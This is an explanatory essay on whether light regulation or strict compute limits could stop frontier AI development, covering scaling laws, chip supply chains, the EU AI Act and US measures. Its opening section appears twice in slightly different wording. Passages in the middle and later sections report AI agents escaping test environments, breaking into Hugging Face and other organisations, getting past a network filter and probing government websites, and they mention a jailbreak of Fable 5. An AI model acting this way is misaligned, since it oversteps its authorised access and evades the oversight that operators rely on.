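# Light Regulation or Strict Compute Limits: What It Would Take to Stop Frontier AI Development

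## Why computing power is the thing to regulate, and how far controls can go

Frontier AI development means training general AI systems more capable than any that exist. A small number of companies do most of it, among them OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Some governments regulate this work lightly. They allow it but ask developers to disclose what they are building, test it, admit auditors, or pay fines when they break the rules. Critics say that neither light regulation nor a partial ban, such as a six-month pause or one country's prohibition on the largest training runs, can stop development. They think only strict, internationally enforced limits on computing power would stop it. Others reply that partial bans backfire, or that strict limits would be more dangerous than the AI development they prevent.

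Although AI models are software, all of these people end up arguing about chips because of how developers make the models.

### Training, inference and FLOP

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. In training, a developer's computers run huge amounts of data through the model and adjust the weights to improve its predictions. Training usually starts with pre-training, in which the model picks up general knowledge from a large and varied dataset. Developers then refine the model, for example with human feedback. Inference is the use of the finished model, such as when someone types a question and a computer uses the weights to compute an answer.

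Both are arithmetic, and one arithmetic operation is a FLOP (floating-point operation). "Compute" means both the hardware that does the arithmetic and the amount of arithmetic it does. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, compares the amount to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's performance, measured in FLOP per second, is then like the car's speed.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes the executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked. The order required developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and owners to report any computing cluster able to perform more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster just large enough to report would reach the model threshold in a million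 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, at full speed. In practice it would take somewhat longer, since real clusters run below their peak.

Training compute is harder to count than this suggests because, as the law-journal article notes, there is no agreed standard for measuring it. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, while the EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The final run also uses only a modest part of a company's compute. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a set of estimates from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, found that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and development and inference in 2025. Epoch's earlier work found that most of the research share in 2024 went to experiments. A limit on FLOP per training run therefore leaves most of a company's chip use unrestricted,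 while a limit on chips also affects the chatbot that a billion people use.

### Where capability comes from

Developers buy chips on this scale because more compute has reliably produced better models. A model's error on its prediction task, called its "loss", falls smoothly as training compute, data and model size increase together. These regularities, known as scaling laws, roughly follow a power law, L ∝ C^(−α), where L is the loss, C is the compute and α is a small positive constant, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about the same proportion.

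Practical skills track compute less closely. Early versions of GPT-3, a 2020 language model from OpenAI, could hardly add or multiply, and performance jumped only once training compute reached around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. Either way, compute predicts a model's general capability fairly well but its particular skills poorly.

The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. Better hardware explains only part of that growth. Sastry and colleagues point out that the computing power a dollar buys doubled every two to two and a half years, while training compute doubled roughly every six months. Developers made up the difference by spending more on ever larger clusters.

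The other source of capability is algorithmic progress, meaning better methods and data that lower the compute needed to reach a given level. The people who developed the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, had about as much data and compute as their predecessors. A simple way to combine compute and algorithmic efficiency is to multiply them. If methods become twice as efficient, a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP achieves what once took 10^26. The law-journal article cites estimates that this efficiency doubles about every nine months for language models.

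A limit on chips would probably slow algorithmic progress as well, because researchers need chips to run the experiments that test new methods. It is hard to say by how much.

### Why regulators reach for the chips

Sastry and his co-authors, who came from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, gave the standard argument for regulating compute, which is that it has properties other inputs to AI development lack. They did not prescribe policies, and they disagreed about which ones would be desirable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of the field, still bases the case on three of those properties, and calls compute the most prominent regulatory lever in both existing laws and proposed treaties.

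Compute is detectable because a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips in a building with its own large power and cooling supply. In early 2024 the paper described clusters drawing dozens of megawatts. OpenAI has since reported 1.9 gigawatts across its fleet at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 two years before. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts the power needs of the world's AI chips at over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City consumes. Frontier projects have become harder to hide, though a secret project might settle for less computing power, and an owner could put a data centre underground. Seeing a data centre also doesn't show what it is used for, and most large ones do ordinary computing.

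Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Two users also cannot use the same capacity at the same time. A published algorithm, by contrast, is easy to copy, as the American government learned in the 1970s when it failed to restrict the RSA encryption method. Trained models can be copied just as easily once somebody steals or releases their weights.

Compute is also quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and look up their specifications. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, named after an Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database calculates it by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. Google's TPUv7, for example, equals about 2.3 H100s. Real performance can differ from these published specifications.

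None of this shows that a government must regulate training rather than use, and most product law regulates use. Sastry and colleagues argue that rules on use would not be enough, for two reasons. First, a single copy of a model runs on relatively little hardware, so regulators would miss many of the places where people run it, especially after a theft. Second, some harms spread far beyond the place of use. For example, once a model has designed a pathogen, people can share the design like any other file. I think the first reason is stronger here because it applies to any model worth stealing.

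## Why computing power is the thing to regulate, and how far controls can go

Frontier AI development is the effort to train general AI systems more capable than any that exist. A small number of companies do most of it, among them OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Some governments regulate this work lightly. They allow it but ask developers to disclose what they are building, test it, admit auditors, or pay fines when they break the rules. Critics say that neither light regulation nor a partial ban, such as a six-month pause or one country's prohibition on the largest training runs, can stop development. They think only strict, internationally enforced limits on computing power would stop it. Others reply that partial bans backfire, or that strict limits would be more dangerous than the development they prevent.

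All of these people end up arguing about chips, even though AI is software, because of how developers make AI models.

### Training, inference and FLOP

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. In training, a developer's computers run enormous amounts of data through the model and adjust the weights to improve its predictions. Training starts with pre-training, in which the model picks up general knowledge from a large and varied dataset. Developers then refine the model, for example with human feedback. Using the finished model is called inference. For example, when someone types a question, a computer runs it through the weights to produce an answer.

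Both consist of arithmetic operations, which are counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). "Compute" can mean the hardware that does the arithmetic or the amount of arithmetic it does. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, compares the amount to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's performance, measured in FLOP per second, then corresponds to the car's speed.

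*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes the executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked. The order required developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and owners to report any computing cluster able to perform more than 10^20 operations per second. Running at full speed, a cluster just large enough to report could reach the model threshold in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. In practice it would take somewhat longer, since real clusters run below their peak.

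Training compute is hard to count consistently because there is no agreed standard for measuring it. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, while the EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The final run also uses only part of a company's computing power. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development. Epoch's earlier work found that most of the research share in 2024 went to experiments. A limit on FLOP per training run can therefore leave most of a company's chips unrestricted, while a limit on chips also affects the chatbot that a billion people use.

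### Where capability comes from

Developers buy chips on this scale because training with more compute has reliably produced better models. A model's error on its prediction task, called its loss, falls along a smooth curve as training compute rises together with data and model size. Researchers call these regularities scaling laws. The curve is roughly a power law, L ∝ C^(−α), where L is the loss, C the compute and α a small positive constant, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about the same proportion.

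Practical skills improve less steadily with compute. Early versions of GPT-3, a 2020 language model from OpenAI, could hardly add or multiply, and performance jumped only at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. Either way, compute predicts a model's general capability fairly well but its particular skills poorly.

The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. Better hardware explains only part of that growth. Sastry and colleagues point out that the computing power a dollar buys doubled every two to two and a half years, while training compute doubled roughly every six months. The rest of the growth came from spending more money on ever larger clusters.

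The other source of capability is algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods and data that lower the compute needed to reach a given level. The people who developed the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, had about as much data and compute as their predecessors. A simple way to combine compute and algorithmic efficiency is to multiply them. If methods become twice as efficient, a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP achieves what once took 10^26. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites estimates that this efficiency doubles about every nine months for language models.

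Researchers test new methods by running experiments on chips, so a limit on chips would probably slow algorithmic progress too, though it is hard to say by how much.

### Why regulators reach for the chips

Sastry and colleagues, from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, set out the argument for regulating compute at length, claiming that it has properties other inputs lack. They did not prescribe policies, and they disagreed about which ones would be desirable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of the field, still bases the case on three of those properties and calls compute the most prominent regulatory lever in both existing laws and proposed treaties.

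Compute is detectable because a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips in a building with a large power and cooling supply. Clusters described in early 2024 drew dozens of megawatts. OpenAI has since reported 1.9 gigawatts across its whole fleet at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 two years before. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts the power needs of the world's AI chips at over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City consumes. Frontier training has become harder to hide, though a secret project might use less compute, and an owner could put a data centre underground. Even seeing a data centre doesn't show what it is used for, and most large ones do ordinary computing.

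Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. A published algorithm is hard to restrict because it costs almost nothing to copy. The American government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. Trained models are also hard to restrict once someone steals or releases the weights.

Compute is also quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips and look up their specifications. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, named after an Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database calculates it by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. A Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. These figures are based on the chips' specifications, and real performance can differ.

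Most product law applies to how a product is used, but Sastry and colleagues think rules on using AI models, rather than training them, would not be enough against the worst risks. A single copy of a model runs on relatively little hardware, so regulators would miss many of the places where people run it, especially if it were stolen. Some harms also spread far beyond the place of use. For example, a pathogen design produced by a model can be shared like any other file.

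### The supply chain, from lithography to data centres

Few companies make AI chips, and each depends on the one before it in the supply chain. The chain begins with lithography, the printing of circuit patterns on silicon with light. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that use it. The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* puts the price at $200 million to $300 million each and ASML's output at about 70 a year. Nikon and Canon, which long dominated lithography, never managed to build an EUV machine.

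China is trying to build its own EUV machines. Jacobs, in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, cites a Reuters report that engineers in Shenzhen completed a prototype in early 2025 that generates EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The official target for chips is 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more likely. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports a second effort, a prototype light source from the startup Langdao Silex, and quotes specialists who see political signalling in such announcements. Experts doubt that China can develop a viable machine within a decade. Meanwhile, Chinese firms make chips a few generations behind by exposing them repeatedly on older machines, which costs more. ASML's monopoly looks safe for some years, but a treaty meant to last for decades could not rely on it.

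ASML's most important customer is TSMC of Taiwan. TSMC makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. Its main rival is Samsung. AI chips also need fast memory, which comes from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. A new factory takes two to four years to build, and customers have already booked TSMC's newest production lines through 2028, so nobody could quickly replace a supplier that closed.

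Among chip designers, Nvidia accounted for about 65.5 percent of the AI computing power shipped in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of the five largest. Google supplied a little over a fifth and Huawei about 3 percent. Controls on Nvidia alone would miss about a third of the supply. Controls at TSMC would cover far more, because it also makes chips for Google and AMD.

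The chips end up in data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent most of what they use. Another Epoch AI estimate, offered as a best guess, is that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by that date, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of them. Closing the factories would not affect the chips already sold, and chips last for several years, so limiting what developers can do now also requires regulating the data centres.

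### From disclosure to dismantling

Governments could use these facts gently or severely. From mild to strict, the main options are:

- Disclosure duties: developers report what they are training, with how much compute, and what their safety tests found.
- Audits and fines: outsiders check those reports, and a developer that misleads them or skips a test pays for it.
- Licences: nobody may start a training run above a set size, or use a large block of chips, without permission.
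- A temporary pause: developers halt the largest runs for a fixed term and then resume.
- A compute cap in one country: the law forbids any run above a set number of FLOP inside its borders.
- An international cap with inspections: many states accept the same ceiling and let inspectors check chips and their use.
- Removal of the chips and factories: governments buy up or destroy advanced AI chips and shut the plants that make them.

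A compute threshold is easy to confuse with a compute cap. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that crosses the threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes on extra duties but may continue, whereas a cap at the same number would forbid the run. Disclosure, audits and fines are light regulation, the pause and the one-country cap are partial bans, and inspected international caps and the removal of chips are strict enforcement. Licences are hard to classify because their strictness depends on how often the regulator refuses one. Critics worry that licensing would shut out new competitors and let incumbents capture the regulator.

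### Safer, slower, stopped

Some people who argue over these controls want AI development to be safer, some want it to be slower, and some want it to stop. Audits can make development safer without slowing it, since a developer that passes every audit may be training larger models faster than before. American export controls have barred sales to China of the chips most relevant to AI since October 2022. These controls aim to slow a rival and do not make American laboratories more careful.

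A shortage of chips can slow AI developers without any law. CNAS reports that chip production became the tightest constraint on AI companies in 2026, and that firms short of compute must ration customers' access, raise prices, cut research or train smaller models. But a shortage doesn't obviously make models safer, and growth has been fast. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025.

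A rule to stop AI development is much harder to make effective than a safety standard. A safety standard achieves much of its purpose if it binds four of the five leading developers, but a stop fails if the fifth carries on. A stop also has to last, because a six-month pause delays development by only about six months even if everyone obeys it. A complete stop to new training would still leave existing models in use, with whatever faults they have.

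Whether strict limits could stop development depends on three questions, on which the positions differ. The first is how long a compute limit stays effective as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months, developers would get sixteen times as much out of the same number of FLOP after three years, so a cap would have to fall to keep its effect.

Even if inspectors accounted for 99 percent of the world's AI chips, the missing 1 percent would be nearly twice what OpenAI had at the end of 2023, the year it released GPT-4. Epoch estimates that OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents then, which is half a percent of the total sold by the end of 2025.

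Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States host the main bottlenecks in the chip supply chain, so a few governments could do a great deal by agreement. But China has its own chipmakers and is working on the parts of the supply chain it lacks. Anyone who proposes strict enforcement has to explain why China and the United States would both accept it, and what the other members would do to a state that refused to join or that signed and cheated.

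## The case for light rules, and their record so far

One point in favour of light regulation is that legislators can pass it. Every frontier AI law passed so far in Europe and America takes this form. A legislator who doubts that AI will ever cause a catastrophe may still want companies to tell the government when their models break into someone's computers. But an international cap on computing power would need several countries to agree about the danger.

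Light rules also help governments prepare to enforce stricter ones. To enforce a compute cap, officials would need to know which companies train which models, and they would need inspectors who can check what companies report. Reporting duties and audits begin to supply both, so even someone who wants much stricter limits in five years has a reason to support them now.

Mistakes are also easier to reverse under light rules. A legislature can repeal a reporting duty and lose little, but a government that had closed its chip factories and then changed its mind would wait years for new ones. Meanwhile, people keep benefiting from AI. In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), Steven Koonin, a former Under Secretary for Science at the US Department of Energy, lists drug discovery, medical diagnosis, weather forecasting and software among the fields that already gain from it. He thinks that doctors,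 farmers and programmers would sooner or later defeat any government that tried to hold AI back.

If light rules prove too weak, governments can tighten them. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, but the European Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, until August 2026. A later amendment could require developers to get a licence before training a model instead of only reporting it. This plan works only if a warning comes early enough and the government acts on it.

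The compute thresholds in these laws have a limited purpose. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* treats a threshold as a first filter. Training compute is used to identify the few models that might be dangerous, and closer scrutiny then establishes which of them are. Errors in the filter do fairly little harm. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold only has to do some paperwork, and regulators can correct the filter. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", but its developer may argue that it doesn't, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold based on its capabilities.

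A filter still goes out of date as algorithms improve. At the nine-month doubling rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take 10^25 in about two and a half years. Regulators would then have to lower the threshold or designate more models by hand.

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defended stronger limits in 2023. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) at more than 10 percent if development continued as it was going. If everyone had shared his views, he wrote, the world would have paused work on more capable models, the chips to train them and better algorithms. He was much less sure about weaker measures, but he thought an American law against training runs larger than the largest at the time would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at home, none abroad and no limits on hardware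 or algorithms. Such a law would show other countries how seriously Americans took the danger, and he hoped better enforcement would follow. He said he had "very low confidence" in this judgement.

He would have opposed a pause based on executive orders if the next president was likely to overturn them and enforcement was spotty. The two policies would restrict much the same training runs, so most of the good he expected from the first came from its public support and its chance of lasting, and only a little from the training it would prevent.

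Karnofsky also backed voluntary company policies that set conditions for pausing. He thought people who disagreed about the size of the risk could accept these policies, though he said regulation would have to go further. He disclosed that his wife is the president of Anthropic, one of the companies whose policies were at issue.

### What the rules require

None of the measures in this table gives officials a clear power to halt a training run.

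| Measure | Who must comply | Main duties | Penalty | Power to halt training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 FLOP | Test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No clear power, but the Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market |
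| California's SB 53 | Developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents | Up to $1 million per violation | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, defined much as in California | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | None |
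| White House Accord | Six companies that signed | Set internal controls, hire an external auditor, have a board committee oversee both | None | None |

The AI Act has by far the heaviest penalties. A company with annual sales of $50 billion could face a fine of $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission's powers to evaluate models, restrict them and fine their providers began on 2 August 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

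How far those powers reach into training is uncertain, because the Act exempts some research before a product goes on sale. Two sets of incidents made the question urgent in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, from the French technology site KultureGeek, explains that a testing partner had misconfigured the test and given Claude real internet access. It also notes that Article 55 of the Act still obliges providers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks that arise during development.

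The Commission may soon test that reading. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expect the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027. They think the break-ins could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission won that argument, it would have authority over work done before a model goes on sale.

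So far the Commission has used its powers to request information. It sent the first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after those powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked the largest companies how they use outside experts to test their models and how they monitor the models after release. In early November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the summer's incidents. Both had replied by 24 November, and the Commission has fined neither.

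Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in an interview covered by ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still had no overall view of how many there had been or which had taken place in Europe. It had learned of some from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. This is a mixed result for the argument that light rules inform governments, because the Act gave the Commission the right to ask about incidents, but companies can't report those they haven't noticed.

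California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, largely lets developers choose their own safety standards. Large developers must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and must follow what they publish. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, so it has had little chance to affect anything yet.

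Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires safety audits. California has since passed laws that set up a process for validating AI auditors, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If an auditor finds that a safeguard doesn't work, somebody else must have the power to make the developer fix it.

The federal government has relied on voluntary measures. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that invites companies to submit their most capable models for government review before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) notes that he had revoked Biden's compulsory reporting rules 17 months earlier. Koonin adds that the new order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licences, and that Trump had withdrawn a more ambitious draft.

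The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer SpaceXAI, signed the one-page document. They promised controls to keep models from hacking or helping with biological and chemical attacks, and an internal team to check that the controls work. An external auditor would check the team, and independent board members would oversee both. The Accord has no enforcement mechanism. *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, reports that Trump called it "morally binding".

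The accord also had no deadlines until 3 December, when officials met the companies again. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to set up the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the January deadline. The auditors have therefore had almost no time to find anything. Congress has been considering the FRONTIER Act, which would put similar duties into law.

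### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The American government did stop a frontier model from operating in June 2026, but it used none of these measures. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. Mythos 5 was Anthropic's most capable model, and Fable 5, released three days earlier, was a public version with added safeguards against misuse. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company switched both models off for every customer to be sure of complying.

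The government believed that someone had found a jailbreak, a way to get past Fable's safeguards and reach the hacking skills of Mythos. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies Amazon as the partner that reported it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, would not confirm to Congress that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter. According to S&P Global, he said the government had based its decision on its own evaluation of the risks. Anthropic disputed the danger, saying the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do.

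The Bureau normally controls what American firms send abroad. It acted through an "is informed" letter, which it can use to tell a single company privately that it now needs an export licence. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, finds the legal basis doubtful. The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China (15 C.F.R. § 744.22), yet it barred foreigners of every nationality. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security (50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)).

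Neither text establishes that using a model counts as an export. Under the export rules, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States can count as sending it to that person's home country, but only if the technology is "released". Someone who types a question to Fable sees the answer but not the weights or the code. The Bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

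The government could reply that users can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay compares this to reconstructing source code from finished software, which a skilled engineer can do with much effort. The rules on releases to foreigners inside the country still exempt finished software. Legion, a small legal software company, sued on 23 June to have the order thrown out. Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* quotes the company's claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

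The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the letter. It had eased some of those on Mythos four days earlier. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had promised to deter and address security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* adds that the company would install new filters against hacking requests and give officials access to models before release. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that the department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its promises.

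So the American government was able to cut off users' access to a model within hours. It also gained reports of misuse and early access to models, much the same things that supporters of light regulation want to require by law. But the order restricted who could use two models and did not forbid Anthropic from training others. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Sonnet 5, when the controls ended.

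The affair also affected OpenAI, which agreed to the government's request to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of officially approved partners but objected to this as a long-term arrangement. Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear statutory process. It warned that if officials recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, new releases would essentially stop across the industry. A government willing to apply that standard could do far more than light regulation normally does, but it would need a stronger legal basis than a letter about exports.

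### The companies' own pauses and pledges

OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. The pause covered work to prepare its latest models for release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Six days after that run restarted, OpenAI began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

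Anthropic responded to its own break-ins with narrower measures. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted on 31 August, that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning tasks for several weeks. It released another flagship model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September.

OpenAI's second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. It then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools such as web access, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI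 set no fixed length for the pause and made the restart conditional on better safeguards. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably kept to what its users authorised.

Both companies presented these pauses as their own decisions. Each was responding to a problem that had already occurred inside the company. Models had got out of places where they were supposed to stay, so pausing the affected work was in the company's own interest. These cases give little reason to expect a company to pause over a danger that is still hypothetical, especially if the pause might last for years while competitors carry on.

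Anthropic had addressed that harder case in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, dropped the commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Karnofsky had hoped this kind of conditional promise would spread through the industry and then into law, but it lasted less than three years at the company most associated with it. The August pause shows that Anthropic will still stop some work without such a promise, but the dropped commitment had covered an open-ended stop.

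Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, addressed the problem of competitors in his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, having the companies coordinate the pace of progress, and having governments cooperate globally. Anthropic immediately committed to having the evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the essay and promised to match that commitment. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together.

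A company can admit evaluators on its own, but coordination requires other companies, and competitors that agree to limit or slow production risk breaking antitrust law. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to "pace" development. Without a law permitting such agreements, companies that want one may find it too risky.

### Whether progress slowed

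Frontier progress did not visibly slow in these months. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, slightly above the 14 a year that Epoch measured for the period since September 2024. Scores on some individual tests rose much faster. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments that people can solve without instructions, the best frontier model scored about half a percent when the test appeared in March 2026. In September, Astra scored 62.7 percent under the organisers' standard conditions.

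The rules and pauses may still have had some effect. Nobody knows how fast progress would have been without them, and a two-week pause would be almost impossible to detect. Even if it had stopped all progress everywhere, it would have taken only about 0.6 points off a yearly gain of 16. The Commission's powers were a month old when OpenAI released Astra, so developers had done most of the work on the year's models before anyone could enforce the European rules against them. A model's score also appears only when the model is released, so the effects of a pause in September might not show until 2027.

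Progress can also lead to regulation. More capable agents caused the summer's incidents, which led to the pauses, the Commission's questions and some of the pressure for the Accord. Regulation can therefore coincide with faster progress because the progress provoked it, which the dates alone would not reveal.

Frontier development continued at about its earlier rate while SB 53 was in force and the AI Act was coming into force, and no regulator is known to have used either law to halt a training run. People who want a stop can fairly say that these laws have not produced one. Supporters of the laws can answer that they were written to make development safer. There is still little evidence on whether they have done so. The EU's reporting duty brought some incidents to officials' attention, but only after they had happened.

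### Koonin's case against regulating development

Koonin would not expect any domestic law to do much better. He distinguishes between regulating how AI is used and regulating the development of more capable models. A government can regulate the use of AI in hiring, lending, medicine or policing inside its own borders, and often already does. He describes the development of more capable models as a global activity, with published methods and commercially available chips, that no single government can restrain.

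He gives three reasons. First, inspectors would have little to inspect. A country that wants nuclear weapons needs enrichment plants or reactors, which satellites and air samples can reveal, but a data centre that trains a dangerous model looks from outside like one that forecasts the weather. Second, he expects states to abandon any agreement that reduces their military power. Third, he thinks the benefits of AI are too widely spread for voters to give them up for long, even if a treaty required it.

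The first reason is weaker for frontier AI than for AI in general. Koonin's examples are a model with 70 billion parameters (weights) trained on rented computers and a determined person with a credit card and a cloud account. Either could produce something useful or harmful, but neither comes near the scale of a frontier training run, which is much harder to hide. His argument is stronger for finished models and published methods, which are easy to copy.

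He also doubts that a government could supervise even its own AI companies as closely as it supervises banks. Banks can't escape supervision because they depend on charters, deposit insurance and the central bank. An AI company that found supervision intolerable could move abroad, spread out its work or publish its models. The Fable affair suggests that this threat is weaker than he claims. Anthropic obeyed the order the same day, even though it thought the order mistaken and the legal basis was doubtful. A company that depends on American data centres and customers also can't easily move. But the order lasted only 18 days, and a permanent ban on frontier training would give a company much more reason to leave.

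Koonin proposes a form of light regulation. AI companies in the United States would have to keep detailed records of what their models can do, what testers found when they tried to make the models misbehave, and what went wrong in use. A government body could read those records in confidence and require fixes. He admits these duties can decay into "compliance theater". He would seek only narrow international agreements, for example against using AI to design biological weapons or to attack the systems that control nuclear weapons. He would also strengthen defences, pay for research into how models work inside, and keep American companies in the lead.

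He therefore agrees with the advocates of strict limits that domestic transparency rules will not stop frontier development. He would give up on stopping it and prepare for more capable AI, while they want governments to take control of the chips.

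## The case that light rules and partial bans cannot stop development

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, shares Koonin's doubts about regulating AI development but draws the opposite conclusion. In *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it* (2026), he argues that people who settle for regulation because a stop looks too hard are choosing the harder option.

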